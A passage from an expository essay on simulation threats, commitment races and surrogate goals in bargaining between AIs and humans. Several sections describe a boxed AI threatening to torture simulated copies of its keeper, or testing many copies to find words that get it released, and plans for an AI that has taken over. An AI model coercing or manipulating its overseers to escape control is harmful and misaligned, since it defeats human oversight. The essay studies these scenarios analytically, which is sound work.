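4. By steps 2 and 3, if *x* is provable, then *x* is true.
5. Step 4 is *S*, so the agents have now proved *S*.
6. By step 3, both cooperate.

The argument refers to itself but still ends. Neither agent has run the other, so there is no simulated instance to reward or hurt.

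Critch's argument requires each agent to know the other's rule, and the rules to have the right form. An agent that meets an unfamiliar agent with a billion lines of code may be unable to prove anything useful about it but still be able to run the code and see what it does. The argument therefore shows only that proofs can sometimes replace simulation.

### One forecast instead of a million copies

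The same question came up about Matolcsi's plan to pay AIs that spare humanity. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Lucius Bushnaq compares the AI and humanity to Alice and Bob arguing over a chocolate pie. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight, they might agree that Bob gets a slice about as large as his chance of winning and Alice gets the rest. Bushnaq doubts that Bob could get a larger slice by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins.

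The commenter habryka agrees that running millions of copies is mostly a distraction, but thinks a trade could work if each side simulated the other to find out what it would do. On this view, simulation can provide information, but running more copies doesn't give an AI more reason to comply.

Matolcsi largely accepts this for an AI that values every planet equally, since it would value ten million planets given once as much as ten planets for each of a million copies. He allows that the simulators could give the ten million planets on the basis of a prediction instead of a simulation. They could then avoid running even one copy by using a proof or a statistical model that produces no experiences. If they predicted that the AI would spare humanity, they would make its paperclips themselves.

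Matolcsi would run the copies anyway, partly in case the first AI to take over ignores agreements based on prediction but would comply if it thought it was probably in a simulation. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that humanity would need to run simulations of some kind to work out what various AIs would want and which of them would leave humans alive. If simulations are needed, he considers his plan equivalent to the trade his critics prefer.

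The two plans could still differ greatly in how many copies they create and how the simulators treat them. A forecaster may need only one copy, and has no reason to treat it differently depending on what it does. Even one copy might matter to the AI. If the AI cares about the average welfare of its instances and would have had 1 unit on its own, adding a copy that gets nothing lowers the average to 0.5. But if the copy gets nothing whatever it decides, this harm gives the AI no reason to comply.

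### Replacing the copies

This suggests a test for proposals that involve simulation: whether the agent would still have a reason to comply if an equally accurate forecast that creates nobody replaced the copies and nothing else changed. If not, the copies were a source of pressure and not just of information.

The driver in the desert wants only a prediction, so his proposal would still work if he could predict the agent without creating a copy. The same is true of Alice and of Matolcsi's offer to an AI that wants paperclips and chooses by policy. The Philosophy Defense Force's threat would fail, because without Dup it has nobody to torture and Dr. Evil has nothing to fear. Matolcsi's terms for an AI that wants only to survive would also fail, because they offer and withhold the survival of the copies.

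The company's letter to Ines also fails, but we can't tell from the test whether the copies' rewards or their punishments caused the failure. To see this, suppose the company forecasts her decision and only then creates copies, as a reward or a penalty. The table assumes that Ines chooses by policy and cares about the average number of good years her instances have, counting a year of misery as −1.

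| What the company does | No letter | Ines spares the wood | Ines fells it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs nine copies and treats them according to their choices | 5 | 18 | −0.4 | Throffer |
| Forecasts, then creates nine happy copies only if she would spare it | 5 | 18 | 5 | Trade |
| Forecasts, then creates nine miserable copies only if she would fell it | 5 | 0 | −0.4 | Threat |

In the last two rows, no copy ever makes a decision, so the company isn't using simulation to learn anything. The proposal is a trade if the company would create only happy copies and a threat if it would create only miserable ones. The threat is coercive because the company plans to create instances and hurt them if she refuses, and it can do that without simulating her decision.

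The same change would help the AI that cared about its average welfare and resented the simulators' 1,000 copies. If the simulators created copies only after forecasting that it would comply, refusing would leave it with the 1 unit it would have had without them, so their threat would become an offer.

A causal agent complicates the test. Suppose Ines is a causal agent who wants only to build clinics, and felling the wood would pay for one. The company runs a single copy of her and promises to build two real clinics if the copy spares its wood. Ines thinks she has an even chance of being the copy. Sparing the wood therefore gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 clinic in expectation, while felling it gains 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she spares it.

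If the company uses a forecast instead, she knows that she is the original and that her decision cannot affect the company's prediction. She fells the wood, and the company builds nothing because it predicted that she would. The proposal has lost its force even though it offered her something she wanted and threatened nobody. A policy-based Ines would spare the wood in both cases, because that policy leads to two clinics instead of one. The test is therefore more informative about policy-based agents. If a proposal loses its force with them, the reason is that they care what happens to the copies, not that they are unsure which instance they are.

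Passing the test doesn't rule out coercion either. A company that could forecast Ines's decision perfectly without copying her might still threaten to pay someone to burn down the town's existing clinic if she fells the wood.

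## Whether a policy of refusing pays

The basic case for refusing is that anyone who can foresee a refusal has no reason to make the threat, since threats take effort and usually leave the threatener worse off when they fail. If the company knew that Ines would fell the wood even with the town's clinic under threat, it would have no reason to pay an arsonist.

Yudkowsky relied on this argument in 2010 when he said he would always reset Armstrong's boxed AI. Wei Dai pointed out that the AI could claim to have tortured or spared the copies already, so resetting it would come too late. Yudkowsky answered that he hoped to be someone whom an AI able to simulate him would not bother to threaten, rather than to reset the AI in time.

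### How good the prediction must be

The blackmailer described earlier demands $5,000 from a politician and will otherwise leak a story that would cost her $50,000. Suppose he can predict with accuracy *p* whether she would pay, and writes to her only if he predicts that she would.

If her policy is to pay, he writes with probability *p* and she loses 5,000*p* on average. If her policy is to refuse, he writes only by mistake, with probability 1 − *p*, and she loses 50,000(1 − *p*) on average. Refusing is better when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

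| Accuracy of his prediction | Average loss if she pays | Average loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| 10/11 | $4,545 | $4,545 |
| 95% | $4,750 | $2,500 |
| 99% | $4,950 | $500 |

A causal decision theorist pays no matter how accurate the predictor is. By the time she reads the letter, nothing she does can change his prediction, and losing $5,000 is better than losing $50,000. She would have made a binding public vow to refuse before he chose his victims, but it is now too late. A politician who reasons about policies compares the two columns and refuses if the predictor is good but pays if he is poor. Policy-based reasoning therefore doesn't tell her to refuse every threat.

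If the target loses *L* by giving in and *H* by defying the threat, refusing is the better policy when *p* is above *H*/(*H* + *L*). The man in the alley, who can lose $200 or suffer an injury worth $20,000 to him, should refuse only a robber who is more than 99% accurate, and no real robber is that accurate. If the punishment is a thousand times as bad as complying, the threshold is about 99.9%. A simulator with an exact copy to watch might reach that, which makes simulation threats one of the better cases for refusing.

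So far, the blackmailer has written only to people he predicts will pay, but he has an incentive to write to anyone who is more than 1/11 likely to pay. Suppose his predictions are 95% accurate. If half of all politicians would pay, someone he expects to refuse has a 5% chance of paying, so he leaves her alone. If 80% would pay, that chance rises to 17%, so he writes to everybody, and a politician who refuses loses $50,000 because so many others give in. With 80% willing to pay, his predictions would have to be at least about 97.6% accurate for a policy of refusing to protect her.

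Refusal can also redirect a threat to someone else. One commenter on Armstrong's post said he would destroy an AI that made such a threat, and another imagined the AI apologizing and asking him to send Dave back in.

### Deciding what to refuse

Also in 2010, on LessWrong, Vladimir Slepnev argued that Nelson's plan to deter rogue AIs would fail. A rogue AI has an incentive to modify itself, before it first looks at the outside world, so that it cannot understand such threats. Nelson had counted on moving first, but anyone who simulated the AI would see it make this change before they could threaten it.

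Nelson agreed that deterrence would fail if every AI made itself ignore all threats, even those from agents it considered irrational, and if every deterrence simulation counted as a threat. He asked why Slepnev believed either condition would hold, and whether Slepnev had a concrete definition of "threat".

The question matters because Nelson's promise was a trade for an AI that wanted only to have the quantity *C* calculated. Such an AI would have given up about half its chance of success by making itself deaf to proposals. It would do better to read each proposal and refuse only the threats, which a policy-based agent can do without modifying itself.

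Yudkowsky's rule was to ignore blackmail and respond to "offers of positive-sum trades", though he said he wasn't sure how to derive it. Another commenter tested the rule with an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and offers to stop in return for a concession. The target should refuse if the AI began the torture to get that concession, but accept if the AI enjoys torture and so would have tortured them anyway. Someone agreed in reply but added that the test "reaches into the arbitrary past", because the AI might have decided a billion years ago to start enjoying torture to improve its position as a blackmailer.

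To apply the rule, a target therefore has to know why the proposer is in a position to make the proposal, and it may be wrong about this. If it mistakes a threat for a trade, it invites more threats. It can also miss out on a large gain by mistaking a trade for a threat. In the earlier example with 100 worlds, AIs that dismissed Matolcsi's offer as a threat would forgo a net gain of 410 planets.

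Refusing threats is also easy to confuse with holding out for better terms. In the same discussion, a commenter argued that an offer of 100 paperclips could equally be described as a threat to make 900 fewer than the proposer could have made. Dai answered that the obvious baseline is for each side to go about its own business without trying to influence the other. The 100 paperclips are a gain over that baseline. A target that turned them down in the hope of getting 500 would be haggling over a trade.

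### When refusal comes too late

A blackmailer can study his victim from a distance, but a simulator may have to threaten a copy of an agent to learn how the agent responds to a threat. If the copy refuses, the simulator knows not to bother threatening the original or any more copies. But the first copy has already received the threat and may still face the punishment.

At that point the simulator gains nothing from punishing it, so one that cared only about results would stop. But the company that wrote to Ines never lies, which makes matters worse, because it would have to carry out its promise of misery even on a single trial copy that refused.

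Suppose a simulator always keeps its word and runs one trial copy of Dr. Evil before deciding whether to make more. If his policy is to refuse, the trial copy loses *T* and the simulator makes no more copies. If his policy is to surrender, the original loses *c*. Suppose also that he cares about all his instances and that surrendering is as bad as losing 30 good years. Refusing is better if the torture is as bad as losing 2 good years. Surrendering is better if the torture is as bad as losing 300, even though refusing would have deterred the simulator from making any more copies.

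An agent who is known to refuse threats but receives one anyway can infer that the threatener has misjudged her, that he doesn't care how she responds, or that she is a trial copy. If simulators predict well and run trials routinely, she is most likely a copy. In that case, refusing will hurt her and benefit the original. A copy that cares only about its own experiences would therefore prefer to comply. If it does, the simulator learns that the original would comply too, and goes ahead with the real threat. A policy of refusing protects the original only if its copies refuse even when they are almost sure they are copies.

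A threatener can also use simulation to look for weaknesses in its target. Another commenter on Armstrong's post noted that an AI that can run millions of copies of its keeper can find out by trial and error what to say to get released. A keeper who reliably refuses threats might still release the AI after hearing a sad story.

### Threateners who don't care

Some threateners may go ahead even when they expect a refusal. They may be foolish or vengeful, or they may have committed themselves to going ahead so that an expected refusal would not deter them. They are not making threats in Soares's sense, but their victims still suffer.

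We can add them to the game. Suppose that a fraction *r* of blackmailers write to everyone and always leak the story if she doesn't pay, and the rest predict with 99% accuracy. The average losses are:

If she pays: 5,000*r* + 4,950(1 − *r*)

If she refuses: 50,000*r* + 500(1 − *r*)

Refusing is better as long as *r* is below about 9%. Above that, the reckless blackmailers harm a refuser more than she gains by deterring the careful ones. If she could tell the two kinds apart, she might want to give in only to the reckless ones, but every careful blackmailer would then have a reason to appear reckless or become so.

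The case is simpler when a simulator would hurt its copies of the agent whatever they did. Complying wouldn't help the copies, so the agent has no reason to comply.

Baumann adds that a vow never to give in can itself provoke punishment. Such a vow makes threateners worse off, so they may punish agents who take one to discourage others from doing the same.

### Racing to commit

If a target can protect herself by committing to refuse, a threatener can respond by committing to ignore such commitments, and whoever makes a commitment known first has the advantage. One commenter under Armstrong's post concluded that anyone who expects to blackmail someone someday should publicly promise now to ignore other people's refusals.

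Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone's past malice. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who won't retaliate and might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. When two of these agents play, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each wants to commit as early as possible, before it has thought much about what to commit to. If both throw out their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

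An agent counts as late, rather than early, if it has already learned of the other's commitment when it chooses its own, regardless of clock time. It can learn of the commitment by predicting or simulating the other, without any contact, so it may have a reason not to look. Another commenter in the 2010 discussion asked why anyone would bother to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent could not make one. Someone replied that the opponent might already have committed to punishing anyone who refused to look. The commenter then asked how anyone would come to believe that without looking.

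A policy of refusing can also cause a war between agents that only want to be treated fairly. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide to punish bullies severely. One thinks it is bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other instead uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

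Two rules for dividing something fairly can give very similar results. Suppose that two AIs are dividing a galaxy and get nothing if they fail to agree. One values its share in proportion to its size, and the other values its share by the square root of its size, so each extra star matters less to it than the last. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7% of the galaxy, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. If the first AI insists on the Nash solution and the second on the other, each will see the other as a bully, and they would go to war over a difference of less than 5% of the galaxy.

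Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious, though he thinks solving bargaining might matter even more than getting an AI to share human values. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends only the narrower claim that the proposed solution can keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Another proposal would make every commitment wait for a fixed period before it becomes binding, so that agents could withdraw commitments that clashed, but this could start new races over when to withdraw.

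### Giving in some of the time

An agent can discourage threats without always refusing them, as long as it refuses often enough. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who accepts any offer will get very low ones, and a responder who rejects every offer below $5 loses a lot when the players disagree only slightly about what is fair. Yudkowsky's responder accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who keeps $6 if the responder accepts, then expects slightly less than $5 and would do better by offering an even split. For the same reason, the responder accepts an offer of $1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

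The same method works in Chicken. Suppose that a crash costs each driver 100. If only one swerves, she loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains anything. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each would then expect (5 − 1)/2 = 2, which we can take as the fair result. Now one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver expects

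0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85

and would have done better to toss the coin. The driver who usually swerves expects to lose 3.97, which is bad but far better than the 100 she would lose by never giving in.

To deter a threat, the target must give in with a probability below (*N* − *R*)/(*A* − *R*), where *A* is the value to the threatener of a successful threat, *R* of a failed one, and *N* of making no threat. This is the same number as the confidence a threatener needs before making a threat. It is 5/6 for the robber and 1/11 for the blackmailer. The politician can therefore pay at most 9% of the time, which leaves her only slightly better off than if she always refused.

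For most simulation threats, the limit would be lower still, because the simulator loses so little by carrying them out. If a simulator would gain a million units from compliance and lose one unit by torturing a copy that refused, the target could give in only about once in a million times. Yudkowsky's reset button raises the limit by making the boxed AI lose more when its threat fails. If the AI would lose 250,000 units by being switched off, the limit rises to 20%, though few keepers would accept a 20% risk of releasing a hostile AI.

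Probabilistic yielding seems more useful when two agents disagree slightly about what is fair. Suppose one AI accepts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives the other AI 61.8% of the galaxy, but the other demands 66.7%. The first could agree to this demand slightly less than 92.7% of the time (61.8/66.7). The chance of war would fall from certainty to just over 7%, and the other AI would still gain nothing by demanding more than 61.8%.

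This approach requires a rough estimate of the other side's payoffs, and the forum post that applies it to Chicken recommends refusing outright if you have no such estimate. It also depends on the threatener knowing the policy before he commits. If he commits because he mistakenly expects an easier target, the target still has to deal with the threat. A critic raises this objection to the claim that such policies end commitment races, since those races arise when agents commit before they know each other's policies.

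### Making failed threats harmless

Another approach reduces the harm when a threat fails, without changing the chance that the target gives in. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a research list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

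In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who fears death threats. She changes her preferences so that she also strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Someone who wants her money can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She will be just as likely to pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies.

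Suppose the politician refuses to pay 20% of the time. She loses 0.8 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 50,000 = $14,000 per letter on average, and the blackmailer gains 0.8 × 5,000 − 0.2 × 500 = $3,900. If he instead threatens to burn $500 of his own money, and she responds as before, he still gains $3,900 on average but she loses only $4,000. He therefore has no reason to punish her for adopting the surrogate goal.

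*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies a more general version. Each player sends a representative to play a game and, by default, tells it to play as well as it can. The players could instead agree to restrict the strategies their representatives consider and to have them value outcomes differently than the players do. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every player better off, however well or badly the representatives would have played by default. The players can therefore accept it without agreeing on what is fair or who would win a fight.

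Later work studies what could make players keep such arrangements. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) examine promises that the other players can tell have been broken by watching the game. These include disarmament, where a player promises not to use certain actions. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) consider players who act through programs and have probabilistic beliefs about one another. The paper gives conditions under which each player would choose to join such an arrangement and no player does worse than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands.

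A party that expects no harm if bargaining fails may demand more, just as an insured driver may take less care. The other side will then want assurance that joining the arrangement won't lead to larger demands.

Surrogate goals could in principle apply to simulation threats. The company could threaten to run nine meaningless calculations for a year instead of nine miserable copies, and Ines would respond as if the calculations were copies. But she fears the original threat because she thinks she may be one of the nine copies. For the surrogate to work, she would have to care as much about calculations that cannot hurt her, and the company would have to believe that she did. Baumann suggests that a threatener could check this with a faithful simulation of the target, but that would mean running copies of Ines, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

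Surrogate goals are difficult to implement even without copies. Alice's surrogate goal should not affect what she does when nobody is threatening her, so Baumann suggests activating it only in response to a threat. She then needs to tell threats from mutually beneficial trades, which he considers quite difficult. Threatening the sphere must also remain about as attractive as threatening her life. If platinum becomes scarce, threateners may go back to death threats. In a second post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that neither side will usually know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

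Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested the idea on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model was as likely to give in to the second as it had been to the first. One method explained surrogate goals in the prompt. Another trained the model on its own responses to the ordinary threats. A third used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary kind, and respond to the translation, so that the model chose its response without seeing the original. A variant used a model specially trained to translate.

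Training matched the original responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues still prefer the three-step method because it has fewer side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' behavior by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for training. The results come from models as old as GPT-3.5, which often refused to translate threats, and the target could only give in or not. A target with more options, such as running advertisements to repair the damage from a smear campaign, would need to work out the corresponding response to burning money.

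### Competing simulators

An agent that takes its copies into account has to consider everyone who might be running them. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Bushnaq works out how many simulations an AI that had taken over would need to run to counter humanity's simulations, if the simulations only had to be good enough to fool a young AI.

Suppose humanity has a chance *p* of winning and would then run *s* simulations. If the AI wins instead, it can run about *sp*/*q* simulations of its own, so that a young AI will think it has only a probability *q* of being in one of humanity's. If humanity has one chance in a thousand and would run a million simulations, the AI needs about 100,000 to reduce that probability to 1%. Bushnaq estimates that, to overcome this, humanity would have to give up roughly 1/*p* times the resources the AI would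 lose by sparing people, or a thousand times as much here. An AI that valued planets equally and ignored the number of copies would ask for about the same amount. Bushnaq doubts that this contest would take place, since a well-designed AI would choose the policy that leads to the most paperclips overall.

Greenblatt's warning that AIs that can be influenced by running copies of them "might get mugged for all their stuff" applies to humanity's allies as much as to its enemies. Suppose ten simulators each run a million copies of an AI, demand a tenth of its universe, and threaten to torture any copy that refuses. The AI thinks it has about a 10% chance of being in each simulator's power and almost no chance of being in base reality. Each demand seems worth meeting on its own, so the AI in base reality gives away everything. An AI known to ignore such demands would keep its universe unless the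 simulators were reckless.

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed using simulations for defense too. Dave could promise that if humanity ever has a superintelligent AI it can trust, he will ask it to spend a large part of a galaxy's resources simulating his conversation with the boxed AI. Each copy of him that refuses to release the boxed AI will then get a blissful life. The boxed AI has only the computing power in its box, so Dave should think he is far more likely to be a copy that will be rewarded for refusing than one the boxed AI is running.

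If the boxed AI runs three million copies for a thousand years each, and a year of torture is as bad as losing a hundred good years, the total harm equals the loss of 300 billion good years. Thirty million defensive copies with 10,000 good years each would balance it. If humanity survived to keep Dave's promise in only one world in ten, it would need to run 300 million copies.

Nobody has to suffer in these simulations, unlike the brains in Elga's brain race. But the commenter concedes that the simulations would not reassure someone who gives suffering far more weight than happiness. Another commenter points out that people can't colonize the galaxy without releasing at least one AI, so Dave would still have to decide which AI to trust. Someone who reliably refuses threats doesn't need defensive simulations. Such simulations also work only on someone whom copies can influence, and an attacker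 with more resources could run more of them than the defender.

### Responses for different kinds of agent

How an agent should respond depends on its preferences and on how likely a refusal is to prevent the threat. Let *d* be the probability that simulators would foresee a refusal and create no copies, and suppose they would always create copies if they expected the agent to comply. A policy-based agent that knows *d* can then compare refusing with complying.

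An AI that wants only paperclips, and values each one equally, only has to compare the total payment, weighted by measure, with what it gives up. It can still face threats against real paperclips. Like the politician, it should refuse these when the threatener predicts well enough.

For an AI that cares about the average welfare of its instances, refusing is attractive even if it rarely prevents the scheme. In the earlier example with 1,000 copies, the AI has 1 unit if the scheme is prevented. If the scheme goes ahead, its instances average 0.011 units if it complies and 0.002 if it refuses. It should therefore refuse if *d*, the chance that refusing prevents the scheme, is above about 0.9%.

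An AI that adds up its instances' welfare should accept the same terms, because complying gives it 10.9 units and refusing gives it at most 2. Refusing is riskier for it if simulators promise 0 units to each copy that complies and −1 to each that refuses. Complying then leaves it with 0.9 units and an unsuccessful refusal leaves it with −999, so it should refuse only if *d* is above 99.99%. On these terms, the averaging AI should still refuse if *d* is above about 50%, because it would lose nearly its whole unit by complying, whereas the totaling AI would lose only a tenth of one.

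An AI that wants only to survive, and was already certain to, may still face a threat it should give in to. Under Matolcsi's terms, with 1,000 copies, handing over power gives it an average survival chance of about 99.999%, while refusing outright gives it about 25% if the simulators go ahead. Refusing is the better policy only if *d* is also above about 99.999%, because complying lowers the AI's chance of survival so little that almost any doubt about deterrence is a reason to comply.

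A selfish agent that is sure it will remain the original should try to bind itself to refuse before anyone copies it. If it follows causal decision theory and did not bind itself in time, it should comply whenever its expected harm from refusing, given that it may be a copy, is greater than its expected loss from complying. A policy-based agent can refuse without having bound itself, but only if it is willing to be punished if it turns out to be a copy.

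Agents that care about everyone's suffering are the easiest to threaten. Dai observed that a hostile AI can create and torture simulated people on its own territory, whereas a friendly AI that wanted to harm a paperclip-maker would have to destroy paperclips. He compared this to a negotiation in which one side holds a hundred hostages and the other holds one. Altruistic agents benefit most from a reputation for refusing, but they also lose most if the threatener doesn't believe it. They therefore have the strongest reason to look for arrangements, such as surrogate goals, that make failed threats harmless.

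Refusing makes little sense when accepting leaves the agent better off than if nobody had approached it, even if the proposal also includes a penalty. If Ines cares about the average number of good years her instances have, sparing the wood gives her 18. A reputation for refusing that was certain to keep the company away would leave her with only the 5 she would have had without the letter.
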